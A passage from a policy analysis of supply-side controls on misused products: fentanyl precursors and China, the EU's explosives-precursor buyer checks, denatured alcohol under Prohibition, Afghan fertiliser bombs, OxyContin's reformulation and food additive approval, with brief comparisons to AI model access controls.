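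The rebuttal's method is also cautious. It removes the trend from both series and then tests whether unexpected changes in purity and deaths coincide in the same month. A shortage that built up over a year would mostly appear in the trend, and the two periods contain only 15 and 12 months of data.

Even so, the estimates are consistent with a sizeable effect. In the Northeast, during the second period, each percentage point of purity corresponded to 0.027 deaths per 100,000 people a month. Purity fell by 13.5 points, which would account for a drop of 0.36 deaths per 100,000. The actual drop was 1.02, so purity would explain a little over a third of it. Dasgupta and colleagues think that even this association may reflect a shared trend. But their results don't exclude a contribution of that size, and once purity fell, deaths fell by almost the same proportion in all four regions in the table,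 whereas the earlier declines had been much less uniform.

In *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026) estimated a much smaller contribution from supply. They measured fentanyl's share of all illicit drug seizures in each state and found that a fall of one percentage point in that share was associated with 0.018 fewer opioid deaths per 100,000 people a month. Nationally, the share fell from 28.8% to 23.2%, which corresponds to about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2% of the total decline.

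The 9.2% figure probably underestimates what a supply shock could do. It counts a seizure the same whether the powder is 25% fentanyl or 11%, so it does not capture dilution. The model also includes a separate effect for each month, which absorbs anything that affected every state at once, as a shortage of imported precursors would.

### Other reasons for fewer deaths

The supply of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, expanded greatly over the same years, as did addiction treatment. People who used fentanyl also changed their habits, for example by smoking it instead of injecting it. In some places dealers had begun mixing it with sedatives, which led some users to take less.

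The number of people at risk had been falling for longer. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites survey estimates that the number of Americans with opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, after doctors began prescribing fewer opioids. A 2022 model predicted that opioid deaths would peak in 2023 and then decline. That successful forecast deserves some weight, although deaths fell very abruptly for a process that works through a gradual decline in new users.

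Deaths involving cocaine and methamphetamine have fallen too, which Dasgupta and colleagues regard as a sign of broader causes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those deaths also involve fentanyl.

The comparison with Canada is less useful for testing these explanations than for testing the cartel theory, because Canada also went through a pandemic, expanded naloxone and had an ageing group of opioid users. Within Canada, deaths did not consistently track fentanyl's strength. Opioid deaths in Toronto peaked around the start of 2021, but fentanyl there stayed strong until early 2024. In British Columbia, deaths generally rose and fell with fentanyl concentration, but the link varied widely in strength between health districts and was negative in at least one.

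### What China could have caused

Vangelov and colleagues say only that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". The headline of their university's article, Driscoll's *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (2026), presents the disruption as the cause of the drop in deaths, without qualification.

China's formal controls came too late to have started the decline in deaths, which began in the summer of 2023. In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to renew cooperation on drugs. China's next precursor controls took effect in September 2024, when the monthly rate of opioid deaths was already about half its peak. It first restricted exports of 13 fentanyl precursors to North America in November 2025, and added more chemicals in May and September 2026.

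Informal pressure is a better candidate. In June 2023, US prosecutors charged three Chinese chemical companies with conspiring to supply fentanyl precursors. After the November summit, China removed online advertisements, shut down marketplaces and warned companies about selling chemicals to drug producers. The DEA reported in 2025 that some suppliers had become wary of foreign buyers. A company can stop taking orders long before a new listing requires it to, and a producer who depends on a few such companies would notice quickly.

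That account is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Liu told the subcommittee that a listing does not prove enforcement and should be judged by whether it leads to refused licences, seizures, prosecutions and company closures. One case suggests that a listing can lead to enforcement. In 2024, China told US officials that it had made arrests and dissolved a company, Hubei Aoks, whose staff also faced charges in the United States. A single case cannot explain a shortage across a continent, and Liu concluded that Chinese action may have contributed to the decline alongside other causes.

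### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Deaths have continued to fall, but more slowly. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) reported nearly 68,000 overdose deaths from all drugs in the year to March 2026, about 12% fewer than the year before. Deaths rose in 430 counties and fell in 842. The steepest fall, in 2024, also came before the tariffs that the Trump administration imposed on China over fentanyl in 2025. *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (Mann, 2026) makes the same point about the administration's claims of credit.

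Better evidence on potency now comes from urine tests, which do not depend on what the police seize. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) used tests from people in treatment for addiction. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, fentanyl concentrations fell by 38% in the Northeast, 34% in the Midwest and 65% in the South. People in treatment may differ from other users, but the falls are large and suggest that the decline in potency was real and has lasted more than two years in most of the country. Many earlier controls on methamphetamine precursors had shorter-lived effects.

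In the West, by contrast, concentrations fell by 59% until the third quarter of 2024 and then rose by 268%, ending about 50% above their starting level. Powder was replacing counterfeit pills, which usually contain less fentanyl, and overdose deaths increased in several western states from late 2024. This supports the link between potency and deaths, but it weakens the case for China's later controls, because potency rose while those controls were at their strictest. Producers either found enough precursors or already had enough fentanyl to supply a stronger product.

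A shortage most likely sped up a decline in deaths that had already begun in much of the United States. Pressure on Chinese suppliers probably contributed to the shortage, but nobody has established how much. Even the low estimate from Dahlen and colleagues, if it reflects cause and effect, amounts to about 4,000 fewer deaths a year, which is a large effect for any drug policy.

If Chinese suppliers did cause the shortage, it was because producers in two countries relied on them and a single government could make those suppliers nervous, whether or not a chemical was listed. Such pressure can work faster than listing a chemical, but it lasts only while that government wants to apply it. China has said that US tariffs "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation on drugs, and it timed new export controls in 2026 to coincide with meetings between Xi and Trump. The most capable AI models also come from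 companies in very few countries, so if a government relied on foreign developers to restrict them, its safety policy could likewise come to depend on trade disputes.

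## Explosives precursors in the European Union: checking the buyer

Pressure on a few Chinese companies may have been enough to disrupt the fentanyl trade. The chemicals used in homemade explosives have far more sellers, including ordinary shops. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) says that disinfectants, shampoos and nail polish removers contain weak forms of these chemicals, while industry uses strong forms to treat metal and make medicines. The European Union therefore relies on sellers to check who is buying.

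A drug producer has to keep buying precursors, but a bomber may buy only once, so the check has to work on that purchase. Researchers also have no price or purity data over time, as they do for drugs, to show how often the check works.

### Restricted and reportable chemicals

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) has two lists of chemicals. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use chemicals on the first list above a concentration set for each one. Chemicals on the second list stay on open sale. Sellers must report suspicious transactions involving either list, even for first-list solutions weak enough for anyone to buy. Complex mixtures that contain only traces of a listed chemical are exempt.

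Each country may license private buyers to exceed the first limit for some restricted chemicals, up to a second, higher limit. Anyone may buy a drain cleaner that contains up to 15% sulphuric acid by weight. Between 15% and 40%, a private buyer needs a licence, and above 40% only businesses with a professional need may buy. For four chlorates and perchlorates, no country may license private buyers above the first limit, because legislators found no legitimate private use for them at those strengths.

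One criterion for choosing the measures was whether a product could be sold at a lower concentration that still worked for its lawful use but was much less useful for making explosives. Where such a concentration exists, the restriction affects households little. American legislators had no such option with cold medicine, because the ingredient that relieved the cold was the one methamphetamine producers wanted.

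A licensing authority must consider the applicant's need for the chemical, whether a weaker product or a substitute would work, how the applicant will store it, and any criminal convictions anywhere in the EU. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate. A licence lasts at most three years. The seller checks it at every sale and writes the amount sold on it.

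Most countries issue no licences. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists the measures of the 27 member states and Norway. Seventeen of the 28 countries have a ban, eight have some form of licensing, and the entries for Austria, Germany and Spain name a law but not the system it sets up. Sweden licenses four substances and Portugal one.

### One sale, from request to report

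When a metal-finishing workshop first orders a restricted acid from a distributor, the distributor's sales staff must know that the acid is restricted. The distributor must also be able to prove to inspectors that it has told its staff this. The staff must then establish whether the customer is a professional user, another seller or a member of the public.

The distributor asks the workshop's representative for proof of identity, the workshop's trade, name, address and tax or company number, and what the workshop will use the acid for. It then has to judge whether the use fits the trade. Metal finishing is a common reason to buy strong acid, so the sale goes ahead. The distributor keeps the information for 18 months in case inspectors or the police ask for it.

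If the workshop orders a similar amount two months later, the distributor does not have to ask again. A check remains valid for a year unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones. Regular customers therefore don't have to fill in a form for every delivery, but they also get less scrutiny than new ones.

Now suppose that a translation agency places the same order. It is a real company with a tax number, but it has no obvious use for the acid in its trade. Unless the agency has a convincing explanation, the distributor should treat it as a member of the public and may not sell to it. If the distributor also has reasonable grounds to suspect that the acid is for making explosives, it must report the attempted purchase to a national contact point, which has to be reachable at any hour.

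Five kinds of behaviour in particular should raise suspicion:

- The customer is unclear about the intended use.
- The customer seems unfamiliar with that use or cannot explain it plausibly.
- The quantity, combination or concentration is unusual for lawful use.
- The customer will not prove their identity, address or professional status.
- The customer insists on an unusual way of paying, such as a large amount of cash.

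The seller must report a transaction within 24 hours of coming to consider it suspicious, so a seller who never becomes suspicious never misses the deadline. The regulation makes reporting compulsory but provides only that the seller "may refuse" a suspicious transaction. This allows the police to follow a delivery, but it also allows a seller to report a customer and still complete the sale, provided the customer is otherwise entitled to buy.

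How the rules apply depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable grounds". The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) help sellers and authorities apply the rules, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the regulation authoritatively.

### What online marketplaces owe

A company that sells chemicals through its own website has the same duties as a shop. A marketplace, which connects other companies with their customers, has lighter duties. It must tell its sellers about the rules and help them comply, for instance by providing a tool for checking licences. It must also have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, and must report them within the same 24 hours.

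The marketplace does not have to check the buyer's identity or licence, and it has no general duty to monitor its users. It is also not liable under the regulation for a transaction it missed despite having reasonable procedures. The individual seller therefore has to check the buyer's identity, although the marketplace may be better placed to notice one customer buying several chemicals from different sellers.

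Legislators are considering stricter rules for drug precursors. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reported that two committees of the European Parliament backed a bill in November 2026 that would make marketplaces verify a seller's authorisation before a listing goes live. That check would catch unauthorised sellers before they found a customer, but it would still not identify the buyer.

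### Why the EU replaced its 2013 rules

The first EU-wide rules, Regulation 98/2013, applied from September 2014. Each country could ban private people from buying restricted chemicals, require them to hold a licence, or require sellers to record each sale. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) credited these rules with reducing the amount of precursors on sale to the public. But attackers used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, and Manchester and Parsons Green in 2017.

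The proposal identified several weaknesses, most of which the 2019 regulation tried to fix:

| Weakness | Change in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Registering sales did not deter criminals | Registration is no longer an option; private buyers need a licence or face a ban |
| Firms could buy chemicals for which they had no professional need | A firm acting outside its trade counts as a member of the public, and sellers must ask about intended use |
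| Criminals looked for countries with more lenient rules | Common upper limits and minimum criteria for licences |
| Criminals looked for online sellers, who did not always apply the rules | Explicit duties for online sellers and marketplaces |
| Some companies did not know their duties | Each seller must inform the next business in the chain and instruct its own sales staff |

Registration failed because it gave sellers no reason to refuse a buyer. Recording buyers' names helps investigators after an attack, but it does not deter a bomber who expects to die or gives a false name. Licensing gives the decision to an official who can check criminal records and does not profit from the sale.

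The proposal also warned that terrorists were developing recipes to get round the restrictions. The new regulation added sulphuric acid and ammonium nitrate to the restricted list, according to the news site EUbusiness. The restriction on ammonium nitrate came from the EU's general chemicals law, which already barred sales to the public above a certain nitrogen content. As under the 2013 rules, the Commission can change concentration limits and add reportable chemicals without a new law.

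The UN cannot control a drug precursor until traffickers use it frequently, but an EU country may restrict a chemical on its own territory as soon as it has reasonable grounds to believe someone could make explosives from it. The Commission then has 60 days to overrule the country. Adding a chemical to the EU-wide restricted list still requires the full legislative process, because the Commission cannot do it alone.

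The change aimed at lenient countries is the least likely to work, because it limits how lenient a country can be but does not remove the differences between countries. A French resident cannot lawfully bring home an acid that a Swedish licence holder may buy, but there are few checks at the borders between member states.

Countries have also applied the regulation unevenly. In November 2025, nearly five years after it began to apply, the European Commission listed four countries as still developing new legislation and noted that it had received no further information for seven others. The regulation binds sellers in these countries anyway, but national law sets the penalties and names the inspectors. The list may understate what some countries have done, because they can be slow to send updates.

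### The evidence since 2021

The rules took effect on 1 February 2021 (European Parliament, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, 2019). In June 2020, the Commission had adopted a monitoring programme that set out what data to collect and how often. The Commission's public page on the regulation gives no totals for reports, refusals or licences, so it doesn't show whether any of them has risen or fallen.

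The Commission seems to have decided that the rules needed changing before it finished evaluating them. In July 2024 it announced a revision that would address "the shortcomings identified by the evaluation" and might extend to other high-risk chemicals that people could misuse in attacks, according to *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)* on Europalov, a Norwegian tracker of EU law. In November 2025 the Commission described the evaluation as still in progress.

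A public consultation ran from March to June 2025. According to the European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, it asked about the scale of the threat from "alternative explosives precursors" and how to control them, which suggests that officials are worried about substitution. In February 2026 the Commission's *ProtectEU*, a counter-terrorism agenda, still listed the review as work to be done and did not include a proposed text.

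*ProtectEU* also reports that terrorist incidents in the EU rose from 57 in 2019 to 120 in 2023, then fell to 58 in 2024. The regulation was in force in both 2023 and 2024, so it does not explain the fall. The count also includes attacks without explosives. The Commission's examples of recent bombings with homemade explosives include none after Lyon in 2019, which is mildly encouraging, but the Commission does not present the list as complete.

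Even a clear fall in bombings would be hard to interpret, because the controls might have pushed some attackers towards other weapons. *ProtectEU* describes terrorists using knives and vehicles, which need no precursor. Such attacks are not always less deadly than bombings; in Nice in 2016, for example, a man with a lorry killed 86 people.

The evidence for the earlier regulation was no better. In its 2018 assessment, the European Commission drew on a public database of terrorist attacks and stated that every attack with explosives in the EU since 2000 had killed at least one person. That cannot be right, since Basque separatists alone set off many bombs in those years that killed nobody. The Commission also withheld details of incidents involving precursors, because publishing them could expose weaknesses or harm investigations. This precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot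 check how often a bomber bought from a seller who should have refused.

Governments can count licences, refusals, inspections and reports of suspicious sales, but not the attacks that these prevented. A buyer who was turned away may have been a hobbyist rather than a bomber, or may have bought the chemical elsewhere. The 2018 proposal noted that reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts had increased under the old rules. This may be because more criminals were trying to buy the chemicals, or because sellers had become more alert.

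The number of reports can be a poor measure of how well staff spot bombers. Suppose sellers make a million sales of listed chemicals a year, and ten of the buyers want to make a bomb. Staff report five of the ten, along with one in every thousand ordinary customers. The police receive about 1,005 reports, of which five matter. If staff reported twice as many ordinary customers but no more bombers, the total would nearly double and the police would have a harder job finding the same five.

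Test purchases, like those used to check whether shops sell alcohol to children, would be more informative. Inspectors could pose as customers with a weak explanation for wanting the chemical and publish the share of sellers who refused. This would measure whether sellers apply the rules, but still not whether the rules prevent attacks.

### The American programme that lapsed

The main federal programme in the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began in 2007 and focused on the places that held dangerous chemicals. A site with more than a set quantity of any of about 300 chemicals had to report to the Department of Homeland Security. Sites the department judged high-risk needed an approved security plan, which inspectors checked. The programme also screened people with access to these sites against the government's terrorist database. Roughly 3,200 sites were classed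 as high-risk when the programme ended.

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but an objection in the Senate prevented a quick vote. Two years later Congress had still not restored it. Companies could keep their fences, guards and staff checks, but the department could no longer require these measures or send inspectors.

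These standards mainly protected the sites against theft and attack, so they could not have replaced checks on retail customers. In 2007 Congress told the department to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, but the department never completed the rules it proposed in 2011. American sellers of most explosives precursors therefore have no federal duty like the EU's to ask a customer what the chemical is for.

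The lapse is a poor test of whether the programme worked. Attacks with stolen industrial chemicals were already very rare, so several years without one would be likely with or without the programme.

### When checking the buyer works

A buyer check can fail even when the seller asks every question. Before the 2011 Oslo bombing, which predates both EU regulations, Anders Behring Breivik registered a farming business and bought fertiliser through it. A seller who checked whether the fertiliser suited his business would have found that it did. Checks on legitimate need work best against people who cannot create a plausible cover or do not think to create one.

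In the Oslo case, Norway's official inquiry found that customs had given the security service Breivik's name months before the attack, because of a small purchase from a Polish chemical seller, and that the service did not follow it up in time. Reports of purchases help only if someone has the time and information to pick out the few that matter.

Sellers can judge a buyer's need more easily for some products than for others. Few trades use strong acids, and a distributor who has served them for years will know roughly how much a workshop uses. Need is harder to judge for a general-purpose product, because almost any explanation is plausible. An AI developer that vets customers has the same difficulty, since businesses of every kind have a reason to use a general model.

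Meeting the customer also helps the seller. Three of the five warning signs concern how a person explains the purchase or responds to a request for proof, and a shop assistant can notice hesitation that an online order form would not record. Online sellers can compare orders and payment details, but only across their own customers.

The EU system is weakest against a buyer who tries again. A refused customer has learned which answer to change and can go to another seller the same afternoon. The first seller reports the attempt to the police, which may lead to an arrest if they act quickly, but the regulation does not require anyone to warn the second seller.

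## Products altered to resist misuse: industrial alcohol, fertiliser and painkillers

A buyer refused by one shop can try another. Some suppliers therefore alter the product so that it is hard to misuse but still does its lawful job. If every shop stocks the altered version, trying another shop doesn't help, and nobody has to judge a customer's story. A misuser can respond by undoing the change (reversal) or choosing another product (substitution).

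### Industrial alcohol under Prohibition

Manufacturers use ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, as a solvent and a fuel. Governments that tax drink heavily don't want to tax paint factories at the same rate, so they exempt denatured alcohol, which producers have made undrinkable with foul-tasting or poisonous additives. The United States adopted this exemption in 1906. Under it, tax officials don't have to track each barrel to its final user.

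Under an ordinary tax, making industrial alcohol drinkable again brings little reward. Suppose the process costs $3 a gallon, and the tax makes legal spirits $2 a gallon more expensive than industrial alcohol. Anyone who did it would lose $1 a gallon. If a ban on drinking alcohol then widens the price gap to $10, the same process earns $7 a gallon.

Prohibition banned the making and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. During that time, legal industrial alcohol became the chief source of illegal liquor, ahead of smuggling and home stills, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019). The Treasury Department, which enforced the ban, estimated that by the mid-1920s criminals were stealing about 60 million gallons of it a year, or roughly half a gallon for every American.

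Crime syndicates reversed the denaturing of industrial alcohol in bulk and sold the result to thousands of people, so drinkers did not have to do it themselves. Similarly, one person can remove the safeguards from published AI model weights and share the altered copy.

In 1926 the government responded by making industrial alcohol more toxic. The Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States* describes this as an attempt to deter the public from drinking it. But a danger only deters people who know about it, and the customers who risked being poisoned usually couldn't tell what was in the bottle. Bootleggers knew where the alcohol came from but faced little risk of being poisoned themselves.

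According to History News Network, alcohol poisoning killed 400 people in New York City in 1926 and sickened 1,200, and deaths rose to 700 the next year. The fact-checking site Snopes cites a history by Edward Behr that puts the city's deaths at 750 by 1926, a figure that may cover more than one year. If that figure covers only 1926, deaths did not rise after the new formula. Poisoned liquor had also killed people well before the change, including five in New York on Christmas Day 1922.

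A widely repeated estimate of 10,000 deaths nationwide also combines deaths from stolen industrial alcohol, wood alcohol that had never been fit to drink, and badly made home spirits. Poisoned liquor killed a great many people, but these totals can't establish how many of them would have lived under the old formula.

Officials knew that people would die from drinking industrial alcohol. According to Time, Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, which had campaigned for Prohibition, called anyone who drank it "a deliberate suicide", while Senator Edward Edwards of New Jersey called the policy "legalized murder". Charles Norris, New York's chief medical examiner, held the government morally responsible for the deaths and pointed out that most victims were poor, because wealthier drinkers could afford safer liquor.

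The special denaturing programme ended only with Prohibition. Manufacturers still denature alcohol, but drinkers can now buy alcohol legally, so once again someone who removes the denaturants saves little more than the tax.

### Fertiliser in the Afghan war

Ammonium nitrate is both a fertiliser and an explosive. Calcium ammonium nitrate (CAN) is a blend that still feeds crops but is harder to detonate as sold. Insurgents in Afghanistan nevertheless made it into their main explosive. *Combating Terrorism* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted about 16,500 homemade bombs that exploded or were found by troops in Afghanistan in 2011. About 80% of bombs there used homemade explosives, and more than 80% of those explosives came from Pakistani CAN, making it the source for nearly two-thirds of all the bombs.

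In 2010 the Afghan government outlawed calcium ammonium nitrate (CAN), a fertiliser used in homemade bombs. By then such bombs were the leading killer of US and allied troops. According to a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2010), they had killed 190 American troops and wounded 2,459 in the first nine months of that year. Pakistan banned exports of CAN, but smugglers hid it under other goods on trucks. The border is about 1,500 miles long, and officials inspected only a small share of the trucks even at the two main crossings.

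Pakistan had only two calcium ammonium nitrate (CAN) factories to control, but they could make between 926,000 and 992,000 tons a year, and the US Defense Department estimated that bomb makers needed as little as 240 tons. Even if controls had kept 99.9% of that output in lawful hands, the remaining 0.1% would have been about four times that estimate.

Fatima, the company that made the fertiliser, at first resisted some of the measures US officials wanted. In December 2012 Michael Barbero, the American general in charge of countering the bombs, told a Senate panel that the company had been "less than cooperative" (The Washington Times, 2013). It accepted some monitoring but would not dye its product, which would have made smuggled fertiliser easier to spot.

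By June 2013 Fatima had gone much further. It was stopping sales in two border provinces, recalling stock, allowing outside audits and testing a blend that was harder to detonate, the Washington Times reported. In December 2014 Defense News quoted an unnamed source who said ammonium nitrate bombs had "fallen markedly" as a result. This is weak evidence, because the source gave no figures and the United States had withdrawn most of its troops over the same period.

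The share of bombs made from CAN may have started to fall before the company took these steps. In January 2013, Barbero's organisation said 87% of bombs used homemade explosives and 60% of those explosives came from Pakistani CAN, according to The Washington Times. By those figures, CAN was in about 52% of all bombs, down from nearly two-thirds in GAO's report, while the share with homemade explosives had risen. Insurgents may have been switching ingredients, although the two estimates may not be comparable. A panel of experts had already agreed that insurgents could easily switch, and GAO noted that suitable chemicals were sold in Pakistan and also came from other countries.

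The restrictions on CAN did some harm to farmers. CAN made up less than 10% of the fertiliser that Pakistan used, but it suited some areas well, and both smugglers and farmers in the two border provinces lost access to it. Afghan farmers lost access altogether in 2010. American agricultural officials offered help with alternative fertilisers, which probably reduced the harm.

### The new OxyContin

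OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each pill releases its drug slowly over twelve hours, so it contains much more of the drug than an ordinary painkiller pill. People could easily get the original pill's whole dose at once, which made it popular for misuse and more likely to cause addiction or a fatal overdose.

On 5 August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin, and four days later it began shipping only a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the pill as directed got the same pain relief at the same price, so the change put little burden on them. Purdue was the only legal supplier, so people who misused the drug could not buy the old version from another one.

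Purdue also had its own reasons to alter its pill. It had pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading the public about the risk of addiction, and paid more than $600 million. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, a 2026 study of internal documents, finds that the company returned to the idea of a tamper-resistant pill when federal regulators became stricter about safety. A commercial motive may help explain why Purdue altered its own product while the rest of the market stayed the same, but it doesn't make the pill less effective.

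Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Some people found ways round the change to the pill and others took more pills, but the change apparently put many people off. The later effects depended on which other drugs those people could take.

### How researchers linked the pill to heroin

Heroin deaths in the United States rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014, after changing little for a decade. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared states to test whether the new pill was responsible. They used a national survey that asked people whether they had taken OxyContin without a prescription or only for the feeling it caused. Between 2004 and 2009, the yearly rate of such use ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill led people to switch to heroin, heroin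 deaths should have risen most in states where this use had been common, such as Rhode Island.

OxyContin was reformulated in 2010 to make it harder to misuse. Before then, a state's OxyContin misuse was almost uncorrelated with its heroin deaths (the correlation was 0.019), but from 2011 heroin deaths rose faster in the states where misuse had been higher. A state one standard deviation higher in earlier misuse had an extra 0.50 heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013. The average before the reformulation was 1.06. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, which is evidence against broader opioid policies having caused it.

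Alpert and colleagues calculated that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure is less certain than the comparison between states, because extending the pattern to the whole country requires assuming that the new pill would have had no effect in a state with no OxyContin misuse.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied instead on the date the pill changed. For each possible month or quarter from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the figures before it and another to the figures after it, then picked the point where the two trends differed most clearly, without entering the date of the change into their model. The break came in August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and in September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed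 a significant downward break in the third quarter of 2010.

They also divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone use and heroin deaths had each been above or below the median. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states where both had been high, presumably because people there could easily find a dealer. A crackdown on Florida clinics that sold opioids freely may have added to the rise in heroin deaths, but most of the crackdown took effect in the second half of 2011, too late to have started the rise.

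Neither team found that the new pill reduced overdose deaths overall. Evans and colleagues wrote that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death", but this claim is stronger than their test supports, because the test could have missed a modest fall in the combined total. The combined death rate grew more slowly after the change in states with heavy oxycodone use and little heroin.

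In one small survey that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third of OxyContin users in treatment had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that third, or less than a quarter of the whole group, had chosen heroin. Heroin is much more lethal than OxyContin, so even a small number of people switching to it could cancel out the lives saved among everyone else.

### The case for other painkillers

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) presents the main challenge. Earlier researchers could see how much oxycodone each state received but not which company had made it. After The Washington Post won the release of a federal database of pill sales, Zhang and Guth could separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone, which remained as easy to misuse as before. OxyContin made up only 3% of oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for its higher strength.

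They found that generic pills replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse. Once they accounted for generics, the new pill had no significant effect on opioid or heroin deaths. Heroin deaths instead rose in places that had been more exposed to generic oxycodone, and the rise became statistically significant only in 2012. When they left generics out, they reproduced the earlier teams' results, which suggests that those teams had attributed to OxyContin an effect of generics, which were missing from their data.

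Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, report some checks that bear on this challenge, though they did not set out to answer it. Using state figures for the supply of OxyContin alone, they found a broadly similar but noisier pattern. They also argue that people in the survey were unlikely to confuse OxyContin with other oxycodone, because the survey showed them pictures of the pills. These checks make it less likely that the earlier measure of OxyContin was simply wrong, but they don't settle whether generic oxycodone was the real cause, because the model did not include generic sales.

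Their main result is worse than the original finding. By 2017, a state one standard deviation higher in earlier OxyContin misuse had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people than it would otherwise have had. They suggest that the new pill enlarged the illegal market, into which dealers later brought fentanyl. That is plausible, but seven years is a long time for such a comparison, and fentanyl reached some regions earlier than others for reasons that may have been unrelated to the pill.

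Opana ER, another legal painkiller, complicates both accounts. People could misuse this high-dose opioid in much the same way as the old OxyContin. In *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) found that its use roughly doubled in the 18 months after August 2010, an increase equal to about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use. After its maker introduced a tamper-resistant version in February 2012, there was a further shift to heroin in states where Opana ER had been popular. They estimate that without Opana ER as an intermediate step, heroin deaths in states with the same earlier OxyContin use would have grown by up to 33% less between 2009 and 2016.

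The timing fits Zhang and Guth's finding that heroin deaths did not rise significantly until 2012. But Evans and colleagues found a break in September 2010, which is hard to explain by a product change 17 months later. Some people probably went straight to heroin, while others used a different painkiller first.

Heroin had also been getting cheaper for years. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* (2021) cites a fall in its average inflation-adjusted price from $1,368 per pure gram in 1993 to $688 in 2008. According to *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (2022), some researchers think the move from painkillers to heroin began before 2010. The gradual fall in price helps explain why heroin was such an attractive substitute when the pill changed, although it doesn't explain a sudden break in one month.

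So the 80% estimate is probably too high, and the size of the effect on heroin deaths is still disputed. The evidence that people switched to other drugs is much stronger, since all of these teams found switching and none found a clear fall in total deaths.

### When altering a product works

An alteration can fail because people undo it or because they switch to a substitute. During Prohibition, drinkers had few good substitutes for alcohol, but undoing the change to industrial alcohol was cheap compared with the price of illegal liquor. OxyContin's new form was hard enough to defeat that misuse of the drug fell substantially, but users could turn to generic pills, Opana ER and heroin. The altered fertiliser failed in both ways, because bomb makers needed so little that undoing the change was practical, and they could also use other chemicals.

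An alteration works only if undoing it costs more than the original product is worth to the misuser and no close substitute is available. If the most capable misuser can supply everyone else, the cost must be high enough to deter that person. The product's value depends partly on the market, so a government can weaken an alteration by raising that value, as Congress did when it banned alcoholic drinks.

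A supplier can control the first condition but rarely the second. Purdue could alter every OxyContin pill but not other companies' oxycodone, none of which was sold in tamper-resistant form until 2016. A regulator could have required every maker of a high-dose opioid to change its pills on the same day. That would have stopped people from switching to Opana ER, but they could still have switched to heroin. Graham and colleagues therefore recommend steering people towards less harmful substitutes, such as the addiction treatments methadone and buprenorphine, when a company alters a painkiller.

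Canada considered requiring tamper-resistant versions of oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (2025) notes that most opioid deaths there did not involve the kinds of tampering that such pills prevent, so even a tamper-proof pill would not have prevented most of them.

Evans and colleagues point out that a tamper-resistant pill might do more good over time if fewer people become addicted. They roughly estimated the long-run benefit at only about 120 fewer opioid and heroin deaths a year. Powell and Pacula looked for early signs of this benefit in drug treatment admissions up to 2017. They found no relative decline in the states most exposed to the change, even among people entering treatment for the first time.

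## Food additives: approval, conditions of use and tracing

Unlike painkillers and fertiliser, food additives attract hardly anyone who wants to misuse them. The usual risks are that a manufacturer uses too much of an additive, puts it in the wrong food, or relies on one that later turns out to be harmful. Food law deals with these risks mainly by requiring approval before an additive is used and setting conditions on its use.

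### How the United States approves an additive

Until 1958, the US government generally had to prove that a substance in food was harmful before it could take the food off the market. That year's Food Additives Amendment reversed the burden of proof. The law now presumes that an additive is unsafe until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues a regulation permitting it, and the additive may be used only in the ways and amounts that the regulation describes. The company that wants to sell the additive must supply the evidence. According to FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of a rule it proposed in 2026, that evidence must show "a reasonable certainty of no harm" under the intended conditions of use.

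The eCFR entry for dehydroacetic acid, a squash preservative, shows how such a regulation divides responsibility. It limits the residue, requires directions on the label, and defines the substance by its melting point and a minimum purity of 98%, so a supplier cannot sell a less pure product under the same name.

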